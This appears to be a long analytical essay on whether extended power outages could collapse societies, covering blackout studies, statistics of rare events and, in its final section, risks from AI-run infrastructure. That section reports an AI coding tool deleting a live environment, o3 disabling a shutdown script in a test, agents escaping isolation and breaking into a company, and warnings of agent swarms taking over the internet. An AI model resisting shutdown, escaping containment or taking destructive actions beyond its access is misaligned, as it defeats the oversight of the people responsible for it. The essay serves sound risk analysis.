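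That was roughly the population of the United States in 1860, which was 31 million. But the land could have fed more people than had been born there or moved there by then, so more than 30 million might survive. Fewer might also survive the first year, because most Americans now lack the draught animals, hand tools and farming skills that Americans had in 1860. The comparison therefore can't support any particular figure. In its main report on infrastructure, also from 2008, the commission gives no percentage and warns only that many people might die.

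Blouin and colleagues (2024) were more careful in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*. They built a computer model that links food to the grid, fuel, transport, the internet and workers. They checked it against the Venezuelan blackout of 2019, but that lasted about a week, which makes it a weak test of a model that covers many months. In their pessimistic case, an EMP attack removes 60 per cent of the American electricity supply, recovery is slow, and available food falls to less than half its normal level. That would mean severe hunger, but the number of deaths would depend heavily on how evenly people shared the remaining food.

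### Two weeks without power in Germany

The German parliament's technology assessment office carried out one of the most thorough studies of a long blackout. *Was bei einem Blackout geschieht* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011) assumes that several German states lose power for at least two weeks and sets out what would fail and when.

| Time after the power fails | Expected effects |
|---|---|
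| First hours | Electric trains, most petrol stations and landline phones stop; mobile networks overload; waterworks use up their reserves |
| 24 hours | Most doctors' surgeries and pharmacies have closed; care homes and dialysis centres start to move patients |
| A few days | Shop shelves empty; cash runs short; hospitals lack insulin and blood products |
| End of the first week | Medical care largely collapses, and very many people fall ill or die |

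Petermann and colleagues expect public safety to be in danger within days, though they don't say when policing would fail. They think order would depend partly on whether the authorities could distribute food. Police and rescue services would soon have trouble communicating, because the base stations of their new digital radio network had batteries for only two hours, compared with four to eight in the old one. But the researchers also question the common assumption that people would panic or turn on one another.

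Some supplies would last much longer. Germany's legally required oil stocks could cover fuel needs even in a long blackout, and workers at many depots could fill tankers by gravity. The hard part would be delivering the fuel to thousands of generators without working telephones.

The summary of *What happens during a blackout*, the study's official English translation, warns that it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole". The study's conclusion is milder, describing a national catastrophe that Germany could soften but not control, even with all available help from inside and outside the country. A footnote cites an estimate that a blackout of several weeks would claim a five-figure number of victims. Even 99,999 deaths would be about 0.1 per cent of Germany's population, which is a disaster on the scale of harm but far short of the loss of nine people in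 ten.

The order of events is more reliable than the timing. Petermann and colleagues relied on expert reports and earlier research, and noted that nobody had yet modelled the effects of a long blackout on Germany's waterworks. Some of the experts were also asked about a longer outage. According to EBP's *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures*, the consultancy assumed an outage of about six weeks when it studied transport, finance, communications and prisons.

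A four-day blackout in part of Berlin in January 2026 fits the early part of the sequence. Four hospitals kept running on emergency power, though they transferred some patients and postponed some operations, and two care facilities had to evacuate their residents, according to Xpert.Digital. heise online's *Commentary on the Berlin power outage* points out that many solar panels were no help because they switch off when they lose the grid's signal. The hospitals could send patients elsewhere because the rest of the city still had electricity.

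### A cyberattack that blacks out 100 million people

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, estimates that a grid attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That works out to about $143 per person per day.

GovAI describes this as four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. That estimate can be roughly checked against the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, which cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 1.35 million customer-hours. A hundred million people without power for a week would lose 16.8 billion person-hours, about 12,000 times as much.

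Such an attack would need an organisation that could hit dozens or hundreds of targets together. GovAI thinks that the most powerful states may already be able to do this, but that fear of retaliation deters them outside a war. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, quotes a senior American energy official who thinks the threat is growing, but notes that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

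The insurance market Lloyd's of London examined a similar scenario in 2015, in which 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., lost power. It estimated the total economic loss at up to $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. That is ten times GovAI's figure for about the same number of people, partly because Lloyd's assumed that some areas would be without power for weeks and counted losses in later years. Fortune (2015) reported that Lloyd's considered the attack possible but not necessarily likely.

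The 2003 blackout killed about 45 people a day among New York's 8 million residents. At that rate, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would kill about 3,900. The toll could be lower in mild weather, as in Spain in 2025, or much higher if hospitals ran out of fuel. Either way, the blackout would be a disaster but well short of state failure.

The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, considered longer outages in *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage* (2018). In its scenario, physical damage leaves tens of millions of people without power for weeks or months. The council concluded that this would overwhelm existing national plans. It recommended that people keep enough supplies for two weeks instead of three days, and that communities set up places where essential services could keep running together. The council was testing the country's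 readiness, so its report does not estimate how many people would die or assess whether the government would survive.

### How long would supplies last?

We can compare reserve times with outages of different lengths. If people have enough of something for *R* days and deliveries cover a share *s* of each day's needs, their stock lasts *R* ÷ (1 − *s*) days. To get through an outage of *T* days, they therefore need deliveries of at least

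*s* = 1 − *R*/*T*

Each percentage in the table is the share of normal daily use that must come from deliveries or local substitutes, or that people must do without. If people have ten days of food and the outage lasts 21 days, for example, this share is 1 − 10/21, or about 52 per cent.

| Supply | Reserve | 3 days | 3 weeks | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap water | 6 hours | 92% | 99% | Over 99% |
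| Drinking water stored at home | 3 days | 0% | 86% | 98% |
| Fuel for hospital generators | 3 days | 0% | 86% | 98% |
| Food in shops and homes | 10 days | 0% | 52% | 94% |
| Medicines in hospital pharmacies | 14 days | 0% | 33% | 92% |

The reserves for tap water and medicines come from Petermann and colleagues, who wrote that German waterworks could mostly cover only a few hours of an outage and that hospital pharmacies kept about 14 days' stock. The food figure combines their estimate that shops would empty within days with an assumption that households have about another week's food. The fuel figure comes from the earlier hospital example. Three days of stored water is too high for many homes, since a survey cited by Euronews (2025) found that only about 38 per cent of Germans had an emergency kit in 2022.

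Some people would also run out of what they need sooner than average. If dialysis stopped, a patient who needs it every two or three days would be in danger before the hospital used up its 14 days of medicines.

In a three-day outage, most people could manage if they had stored water. After three weeks, people would depend on deliveries for most of their water, and hospitals for most of their fuel. In a six-month outage, the size of the initial reserve would hardly matter. If the food stock were doubled from 10 days to 20, 89 per cent of food would still have to be delivered, instead of 94 per cent.

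Whether those deliveries are possible depends on what they carry. Bringing three litres of water a day to each of 100 million people would take 12,000 lorries, each carrying 25 tonnes. Running the waterworks on diesel would take far fewer. If treating and pumping a cubic metre of water uses half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and a litre of diesel generates 3.5 kilowatt-hours, supplying each person with 100 litres of tap water would take about 1.4 million litres of diesel a day, or around 50 tankers. This works only if the waterworks have suitable generators and spare parts, and if somebody can produce the fuel and get it to them.

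There is fairly good evidence for the early steps from a blackout to a disaster. Pumps stop without electricity, backup supplies run out, and people die when their medical care is interrupted, as happened in Puerto Rico. In a review of research on long outages, UKERC suggests that the damage could increase sharply when a key service such as telecommunications runs out of backup power. But it found little information on how long mobile phones and the internet would keep working.

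The claim that a continent could lose power for six months is much weaker. It assumes that hundreds of transformers would fail together, that engineers couldn't restore even a partial supply, and that regions with electricity couldn't send enough help. The most severe estimates for solar storms support the first assumption, but EPRI's findings for EMP count against it. Experience in Iraq and Cuba counts against the second. Whether the third holds would depend on how much of the world still had power.

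The claim that everyone would die once stored supplies ran out is also an assumption. Most Iraqis survived the loss of clean tap water in 1991, though many children died. In a six-month blackout, some people could leave the cities, grow food or repair local generators. No modern country has had to cope without electricity anywhere nearby, so nobody can say with much confidence how many would survive.

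The final step, from mass death to the collapse of a society, has the least evidence. A government that could still send diesel to the waterworks might keep its authority even after a terrible loss of life. If it couldn't, it might lose control of much of the country within weeks, and the state could then fail. None of these studies estimates how likely a lasting collapse would be at that point.

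## How much does a record without collapse prove?

No blackout has ever brought down a society. How much this proves about future blackouts depends on how many large ones there have been and how closely they resemble the ones people fear.

### The rule of three

If each trial has the same chance *p* of producing some event, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

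(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*). Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, the solution is roughly

*p* = 3/*n*

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out only death rates above about 3 per cent.

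Suppose the world has had 50 very large blackouts and none ended in collapse. The upper bound on the chance of collapse is then 3/50, or 6 per cent, for each blackout. So counting alone can't rule out that about one very large blackout in 17 would destroy a society, though hardly anyone believes this. Bringing the bound down to one in 1,000 would require 3,000 very large blackouts without a collapse, which would take 3,600 years at a rate of 50 every 60 years.

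The 6 per cent is a ceiling and shouldn't be used as an estimate. Counting doesn't give a good estimate either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that when the count is zero, standard ways of assuming no prior knowledge give conflicting answers. If we first treat every chance from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, 50 trials without a collapse give an estimate of 1/52, or 1.9 per cent. Another common starting point, which puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 100 per cent, gives 1.0 per cent. Both starting points make the absurd assumption that there is an even chance that more than half of blackouts end in collapse.

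The trials also aren't fully independent. Cuba's thirteen grid collapses since late 2024 happened to the same grid under the same government, so they count as far fewer than thirteen separate trials. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) found moderate long-term correlations in 15 years of North American blackouts.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. No modern continent has yet lost power for six months, so for that event *n* is zero and the rule gives no bound.

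### Why the largest blackout so far is a poor guide

Adult heights roughly follow a bell curve, so the tallest person in a large crowd is never ten times as tall as the average. Blackout sizes vary far more. Above some minimum size *m*, they roughly follow a power law:

chance that a blackout is larger than *x* = (*x*/*m*)^(−*α*)

The exponent *α* determines how quickly blackouts become rarer as their size increases. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) estimated it from reports to the US Department of Energy between 2002 and 2018. For blackouts that cut off more than about 140,000 customers, the exponent was 1.31, with a standard error of 0.08. Since 10^(−1.31) is about 0.05, a blackout ten times as large is about 20 times as rare.

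The data include 448 blackouts above the minimum. The formula predicts that about 22 of them would cut off more than 1.4 million customers, and about one would cut off more than 14 million. If sizes instead followed a bell curve with an average and standard deviation both equal to 140,000 customers, fewer than one blackout in a billion billion would reach 1.4 million.

The exponent depends on how researchers measure size. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists published values from about 1.3 to 2.0, mostly for lost energy or power in countries such as China, Norway and New Zealand. These values describe the chance of a blackout of a particular size, so they must be reduced by 1 to compare them with the exponent above. That gives 0.3 to 1.0, which would make a blackout ten times as large only two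 to ten times as rare. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, an analysis of 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002, gives an exponent of 1 for lost power.

If the exponent is 1 or less and the power law has no upper limit, the average size is infinite. The average of past blackouts then never stabilises, because a single new blackout can be larger than all the earlier ones combined. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, found exponents between 0.73 and 1.47 for the cost to customers of five American utilities. Among the costliest tenth of events at one utility, the most expensive cost nearly 1,500 times as much as the least expensive. They think their data, which cover 6 to 17 years, are unlikely to include the costliest possible blackout.

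Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes follow a power law. One theory is that grids stay close to their limits because demand keeps growing and engineers mainly strengthen the parts most likely to fail. Nesti and colleagues think the pattern comes from the sizes of cities, which follow a power law with nearly the same exponent (1.37 in the United States). When part of a grid splits off, the shortage depends mostly on the largest city in that part. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that nobody has fully explained the pattern.

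If Nesti and colleagues are right, a stronger network would make big blackouts only modestly less likely. They suggest it may be more effective to help people get through a blackout, for instance with local generators and storage, which would lengthen reserve time.

### Where the power law ends

The power law can't hold for blackouts of every size. The formula for American blackouts implies that about one in 45,000 of those above its minimum size would cut off more than 500 million customers, which is more than the country's population. A cascade stops at or before the edge of the grid, as it did in North America in 2003 and India in 2012.

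*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) reports simulations in which, under some conditions, blackout sizes follow a power law up to a limit. Above that limit, blackouts become less frequent much faster as size increases. The power law covers a wider range of sizes in larger systems. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) finds that a power law is plausible for the largest European failures but does not fit the whole record, which includes smaller ones.

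This is a good argument against extending the power law to a worldwide cascading blackout. It does less to rule out a common-mode failure, in which a single cause, such as a solar storm or a faulty program, could disable several unconnected grids at once.

The edge of a grid also doesn't limit how long a blackout lasts, and duration matters more than size for the risk of collapse. The evidence on very long blackouts is mixed. Nesti and colleagues cite earlier research showing that they become rare much faster than very large ones. But *The power law character of off-site power failures* found a power law for the duration of failures in off-site power, the supply that a nuclear plant draws from the grid. A plant can lose this supply while the surrounding region still has power, so the result may not apply to whole regions. Ahmad and Dobson set their limit at a total blackout lasting one month,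 but they call this a rough estimate, and it isn't based on any observed blackout.

### Old blackouts and new dependence

The rule of three gives a blackout in 1965 the same weight as one in 2025. In 1965 most people paid with cash, hospitals and banks kept many of their records on paper, and landline telephones drew power from batteries at the exchange. Today a shop may be unable to take payment if its card terminal or internet connection fails, and many people have no landline. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) warn in *Network Resilience* that damage can also spread along the networks that carry goods, money and information around the world.

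We can allow for this by giving older blackouts less weight. Suppose 30 of the 50 blackouts happened when people depended less on electricity, and we count each of those as half a trial. The total falls to 20 + 15 = 35 trials, and the upper bound rises from 6 to 8.6 per cent. If we exclude the older blackouts entirely, the bound is 15 per cent. Nobody knows the right weights, so these figures only illustrate how much weaker the evidence could be.

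However, some changes have made blackouts less dangerous. Emergency generators are far more common in hospitals than in 1965, and a charged mobile phone works for a while without the grid, as long as the nearest mast has power. The United States made voluntary grid reliability rules mandatory in 2007. It is harder to show that the grid itself has become safer. Large American blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, but that record ends just before the mandatory rules took effect.

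These changes probably affect short and long outages differently. Batteries and generators help most in the first hours and days, but dependence on electronic payments and records does more harm once the batteries and fuel have run out. The old record may therefore exaggerate the danger of a one-day blackout today and understate the danger of a one-month blackout.

### Would we be here to notice?

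A historical record can also mislead if the worst events leave nobody to study them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes some natural disasters look rarer than they are.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, each with a 50 per cent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption that only one planet in ten survives. About 500 planets have the eruption, and 50 of them still have inhabitants afterwards. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, this leaves 550 inhabited planets. Only 50 of those, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past, so their inhabitants may think eruptions much rarer than they are. If *P* is the true chance of the disaster and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets with a disaster in their past is

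*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Ćirković and colleagues expect this bias when a hazard could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, its frequency is quite uncertain, and estimates of it rely mainly on evidence from Earth. Their examples are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars.

The bias matters much less for societal collapse. If a blackout had caused Canadian society to collapse in 1965, many Canadians would have survived, and historians in other countries would have written about it. We know about the fall of the Hittites and the Western Roman Empire for the same reason. When survival is certain, *Q* is 1 and the formula gives *P*, so there is no bias. Even if one such collapse in ten killed everyone on Earth, a true chance of 6 per cent would look like 5.4 per cent.

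The philosopher Teruji Thomas doubts that the bias exists even for events that could wipe out humanity. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he compares the problem to estimating how often a coin lands heads while a dog that sometimes barks at heads happens to stay silent. Once we know how many heads there were, we learn nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads. Similarly, he argues, a long history without a fatal eruption is evidence that eruptions are rare, and this cancels the bias. Whether or not he is right, a collapse that leaves survivors causes no bias.

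The way historians classify cases is a more serious problem. If they blame the war whenever a state fails in wartime, they won't count technical failure as a cause, however much the loss of electricity contributed.

### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

Winkler and colleagues argue that prior knowledge is especially important when an event has never happened. In one of their examples, doctors give 167 patients a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see on a scan, and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the risk of a serious reaction is 1.8 per cent. But the doctors also know that the old agent causes such reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients. If they assume at the start that the new agent is probably similar, the upper bound after 167 patients falls to 0.11 per cent.

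For blackouts, prior knowledge comes from comparing how long it takes to restore power with how long supplies last. A two-day blackout that leaves equipment intact and most homes with food is far less than 6 per cent likely to cause collapse, because power returns before supplies run out. We would know this even if there had been only five such blackouts.

To estimate the overall risk, we can split it into steps. Suppose one very large blackout in 1,000 lasts for months across an area too big for outside help, and one in five of those ends in collapse. The chance of collapse is then

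1/1,000 × 1/5 = 1/5,000

for each very large blackout, which is 300 times lower than the bound from counting. To reach the same figure with the rule of three, we would need 15,000 blackouts. Both inputs are invented, but engineers can investigate the first by testing transformers and counting spares. There are no modern trials behind the second. If it were four in five, the risk would be one in 1,250.

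A convincing mechanism can still be wrong, as it was in the forecasts about bombed cities and embedded chips. The historical record is most useful for catching such errors. If a theory implied that half of all blackouts longer than 100 hours end in collapse, the chance that none of the 34 in Johansmeyer's count would do so is about one in 17 billion. If it implied that 1 per cent do, the chance would be 71 per cent.

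## Would AI-run systems fail as grids and software have failed?

As of December 2026, no operator of a large power grid appears to let AI make its main operating decisions, so there is no record of AI-run grids failing or recovering. We have to judge how far the record of ordinary grids and software applies to them, which depends on what people let AI do and how it goes wrong.

### Where AI decides and where it advises

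In control rooms, AI mostly advises. California's grid operator, CAISO, has been testing four AI agents (programs that carry out a task in several steps) to help its staff manage equipment outages. According to Latitude Media, staff tested each agent separately because AI systems can "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article by the grid software company OATI, describes three deployments as moving from pilot to production. The SMART tool in American air traffic control also only advises.

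The US Department of Homeland Security expects AI to move from supporting roles into more complex ones, according to *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), a working paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. In December 2025, Behr reported in *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* that leading language models did poorly on questions that grid engineers should be able to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored best, but newer models have since replaced it, so the result is a weak guide to what AI can do now.

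AI already acts without approval in smaller jobs. RAND describes programs that adjust the heating and cooling of large buildings and others that shift electricity use to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the heating and cooling programs more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 per cent. AI could therefore prevent some blackouts as well as cause them.

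Software companies have gone further and let AI tools change systems that customers are using. Most of the outages that people blame on AI have occurred in these systems.

### Outages blamed on AI tools

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let the company's Kiro coding tool change a customer-facing system. The tool's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report.

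Amazon blames "user error", saying its staff had misconfigured access controls. It says the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon has since required a second engineer to review access to live systems.

Both accounts may be right. Kiro's plan determined what it deleted, within the limits set by its access settings. Amazon argues that any tool or person with the same access could have caused the outage, but one incident isn't enough to tell whether a person would have chosen to delete a live system.

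Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one of them blocked payments and account access for six hours, and that internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has an interest in defending them, but nobody outside the company has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

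IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* reports that neither Microsoft nor the FAA found any sign that AI directly caused the outages of November 2026. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect that engineers had unknowingly introduced in July. The defect took effect only when a routine switch increased traffic while about 14 per cent of server capacity was out of use. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers had stopped responding, and full recovery took over 24 hours.

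AI may have contributed indirectly to other outages that month. Forlini reports in *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) that companies were rushing to fix security flaws AI had uncovered, and that some of the fixes caused failures. Digital Journal's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) gives a similar explanation.

All the AI-related outages with published details were disruptions, the lowest level on the scale of harm. The consultancy Gartner predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Even if that happens, the shutdown might last only hours.

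### Two ways for AI to fail

An AI-run system can fail in two quite different ways. In the first, the AI stops or makes an error that brings the system down. Much as in an ordinary blackout, everyone notices and engineers start to restore the service.

In the second case, the AI keeps acting wrongly while the system appears to work, or it resists people's attempts to correct it. People start repairs only after they notice the harm, which could take months.

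Suppose a utility uses AI to decide how heavily to load its transformers, and the program underestimates their temperature by 12°C. By a common engineering rule, a transformer's insulation ages twice as fast for every 6°C of extra heat, so it would age four times as fast. Transformers with 20 years of life left would wear out in five. The relays would not trip, because the temperature would stay below the level that trips them. If many utilities used the same program, they might all need new transformers at about the same time. A single transformer can take more than two years to arrive.

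Utilities would probably notice the damage from this error early, because they regularly test transformer oil for the gases that overheated insulation gives off. The danger would be much greater if they trusted the program enough to stop testing.

Ordinary software has also kept running after it went wrong. The faulty Down's syndrome program in Sheffield gave wrong results for months. A worse case is Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting program, which reported shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely based on Horizon's figures, while the Post Office insisted that the program was reliable. Horizon ruined many lives without threatening the country, but it shows that false records can go uncorrected for years when an institution refuses to doubt them.

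There is much less evidence about AI that resists correction. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs. The test was artificial and o3 is now an old model. A model that can disable a short program on a test computer may also still be unable to stop an engineer from cutting its power.

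Most failures in the historical record are of the first kind. In the great blackouts, the CrowdStrike crash and the November ground stop, people knew within minutes that something was wrong, and the broken equipment did nothing to hinder the repairs. The nearest precedents for a failure that resists repair are war and cyberattack. Bombers kept Iraq's grid down in 1991, and the malware in Ukraine in 2022 included code meant to delay restoration. But people directed those attacks and could stop them or make peace.

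### One model in many control rooms

If many organisations use the same AI model, one fault in it can make many of them fail at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose ten utilities each use AI to run their grids, and each AI has a 1 per cent chance of making a disastrous error during a severe storm.

| | Ten separate programs, independent errors | One shared program, one shared error |
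|---|---|---|
| Expected number of grids lost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one grid fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | One in 100 billion billion | 1% |

If grids share a program, the average loss stays the same, and it is less likely that at least one grid will fail. But when one fails, they all fail, and no neighbour has power to spare for a restart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same general point about expected losses.

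Small jobs can have a large combined effect when one program does them all at the same time. If a program controlled the heating in 100,000 buildings and switched on 20 kilowatts in each at once, demand would jump by 2,000 MW, about as much as the generation Spain lost in the last seconds before its grid collapsed.

Utilities can reduce this danger by using different programs or by letting a supplier update only a few customers at a time. A staged update works well against a fault that appears immediately, as CrowdStrike's did. It offers less protection against one that appears only under unusual conditions, like Microsoft's defect, which stayed hidden from July to November.

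### Decisions faster than people can check

If an AI-run system makes 600 decisions an hour and a person needs two minutes to check each one, every hour of operation requires 20 hours of checking. A single reviewer has six seconds per decision and will end up approving almost everything. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a human reviewer provides real control only if they have usable evidence, enough time, and the authority and means to intervene.

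Grids, however, have depended on fast automatic decisions for decades. A relay opens a breaker long before anyone could react, and the last phase of the 2003 cascade was too fast for operators to stop. But a relay follows a fixed limit that engineers can look up, so they can work out beforehand what it will do at any reading, even if they have set the limit badly, as in 1965. With a large AI model, they can only test a sample of situations.

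Stock markets provide more experience with fast programs that react to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated traders sold to each other. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses within half an hour. Human review would have been far too slow to stop it. A grid is harder to pause, because customers lose power when it stops.

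### Who could still run the system by hand?

Operators have often kept failures short by switching to manual control. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, engineers drove to substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

People lose skills they don't practise, some faster than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. With the automation off, the pilots could still fly fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. After a blackout, grid operators mostly need these tracking and decision-making skills.

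Doctors may also lose skills by relying on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the fall.

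Regular drills can maintain skills, and grid operators already train for black starts that most of them will never perform. But if AI lets a utility cut its control staff from 20 people to four, those four may be unable to switch hundreds of lines by hand, however skilled they are. Losing the manual fallback mostly makes restoration take longer.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

RAND warns that when AI makes a harmful decision, engineers may be unable to understand its reasoning or see how to fix it. CrowdStrike's programmers could trace their crash to a missing 21st input, but a large AI model makes its decisions through billions of numerical settings, and there may be no single one to correct. RAND also warns that AI may act erratically in a disaster unlike anything in its training data.

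But engineers can sometimes restore a service without knowing why it failed. They can switch the AI off or return to an earlier version, much as the FAA went back to its old routers while the investigation continued. They can also limit in advance what the AI can do, for instance by leaving the protective relays outside its control.

These measures work best against failures that people can see. If an AI-run system is slowly doing harm, its operators have to find the bad decisions among thousands of good ones, which is much harder if they can't tell why the system made any of them.

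### RAND's simulated grid

Tapia and colleagues simulated what happens as more of a grid's operators adopt AI. They adapted an existing model in which some players generate electricity and others buy it for groups of customers. Each player tries to do well for itself, but all incur a penalty when supply and demand don't match.

At each step, the program picks one player to change its output or demand. The player usually chooses a good action but sometimes a poor one:

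chance of choosing action *a* = *e*^(*T* × *u*(*a*)) ÷ the sum of *e*^(*T* × *u*) for every action the player considers

Here *u* is the action's value to the player, and *T* determines how reliably the player picks the best action. If two actions are worth 10 and 8 and *T* is 1, the player picks the worse one 12 per cent of the time. If *T* is 3, this falls to about 0.25 per cent.

In the main experiment, players with AI could consider every possible action, while players without it could consider only small changes to what they were already doing. Tapia and colleagues gave AI to one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type. They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps and scored how well the players did overall. A score of zero was close to the best possible.

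With one or three AI users of each type, the average final score was about −15,000 or −16,000. With six or more, some runs fell towards a much worse score of about −4.5 million, and more did so as the number of AI users grew. A player that can consider every option can also make a very large mistake, and the others may be unable to compensate for it. Players with fewer options made smaller mistakes and steadied the grid. RAND's summary instead attributes the decline to operators without AI struggling to understand the AI users' unexpected moves, but the working paper doesn't support this.

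The result depends on how the model represents AI. Tapia and colleagues also tested AI that let players decide faster, stay connected more reliably or choose the best action more often, and none of these caused the same decline. They changed one ability at a time, so the players with the widest choice were no better at avoiding poor actions than the others. Real AI tools might both widen players' choices and help them choose well, and a higher *T* would make the large mistakes rarer. The decline also appeared in their copy of the original model, in which every player had a full range of choices and nobody had AI.

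The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and its model can't represent overloaded lines or cascading failures, so it is weak evidence about how often AI would cause blackouts. It does give a reason to limit how far an AI-run system can move a grid in one step. In the paper, restricting AI users to small changes avoided the worst state, but the score settled at about −970,000, well below the best results.

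### Is AI another Y2K?

Pinker treats fears of AI as a new version of the Y2K scare. The comparison works better for AI that stops working than for AI that keeps running but acts wrongly.

With Y2K, programmers knew what the fault was and could search their code for two-digit years. Nobody has a list of the faults to look for in a large AI model. Y2K also had a fixed date, which gave everyone a deadline but meant that the failures would happen together. AI failures have no set date, which makes them harder to prepare for, but if they are spread over several years, repair crews can deal with them one at a time.

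The Y2K bug was also passive. It didn't change when programmers tried to remove it, and a corrected program stayed corrected. An AI-run system that has crashed is passive in the same way, but one that can act on its own might undo a correction or find a way around it. We can't judge from the experience of 2000 how hard that would be to stop.

The embedded chips are the part of the analogy that best supports sceptics, and they show that untested systems are not always dangerous. But most of the chips were safe because they ignored the calendar date, and AI models have no known property that would make their untested behaviour safe in the same way.

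### Amodei's warning about a swarm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test, with some of their safeguards switched off, escaped their isolation and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes his estimate of the possible damage as "hundreds of billions of dollars".

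*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security experts disagree about how much damage swarms of AI agents could do. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks swarms could already cause billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify thinks a takeover of the whole internet is nearly impossible because it consists of many networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute points out that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power. A company that supplies the model can cut the swarm off. Attackers who use a freely available model avoid that risk but still have to pay for computing.

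Lee's argument is strong when applied to criminals who rent computers, but weaker when applied to a swarm that has taken over data centres and can use them for free. The data centres' owners could still cut the power.

Amodei's figure is as large as the cost of several week-long blackouts affecting 100 million people, each of which GovAI estimated at $100 billion. Damage on that scale could be a disaster, but the figure alone doesn't suggest state failure or collapse. Amodei adds that the possible damage would keep growing as AI became more capable, and he gives no upper limit.

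### From failure to collapse

Sienicki and Sienicki examine how AI failures could lead to the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. They argue that the harm would have to spread, people would have to fail to stop it, and survivors would have to be unable to recover, but that the AI would not have to be hostile. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. They accept that even a widespread infrastructure failure would not be enough alone, and they don't estimate how likely the full sequence is. Their paper is useful for checking whether a scenario leaves out a step, but it doesn't show that any scenario will happen.

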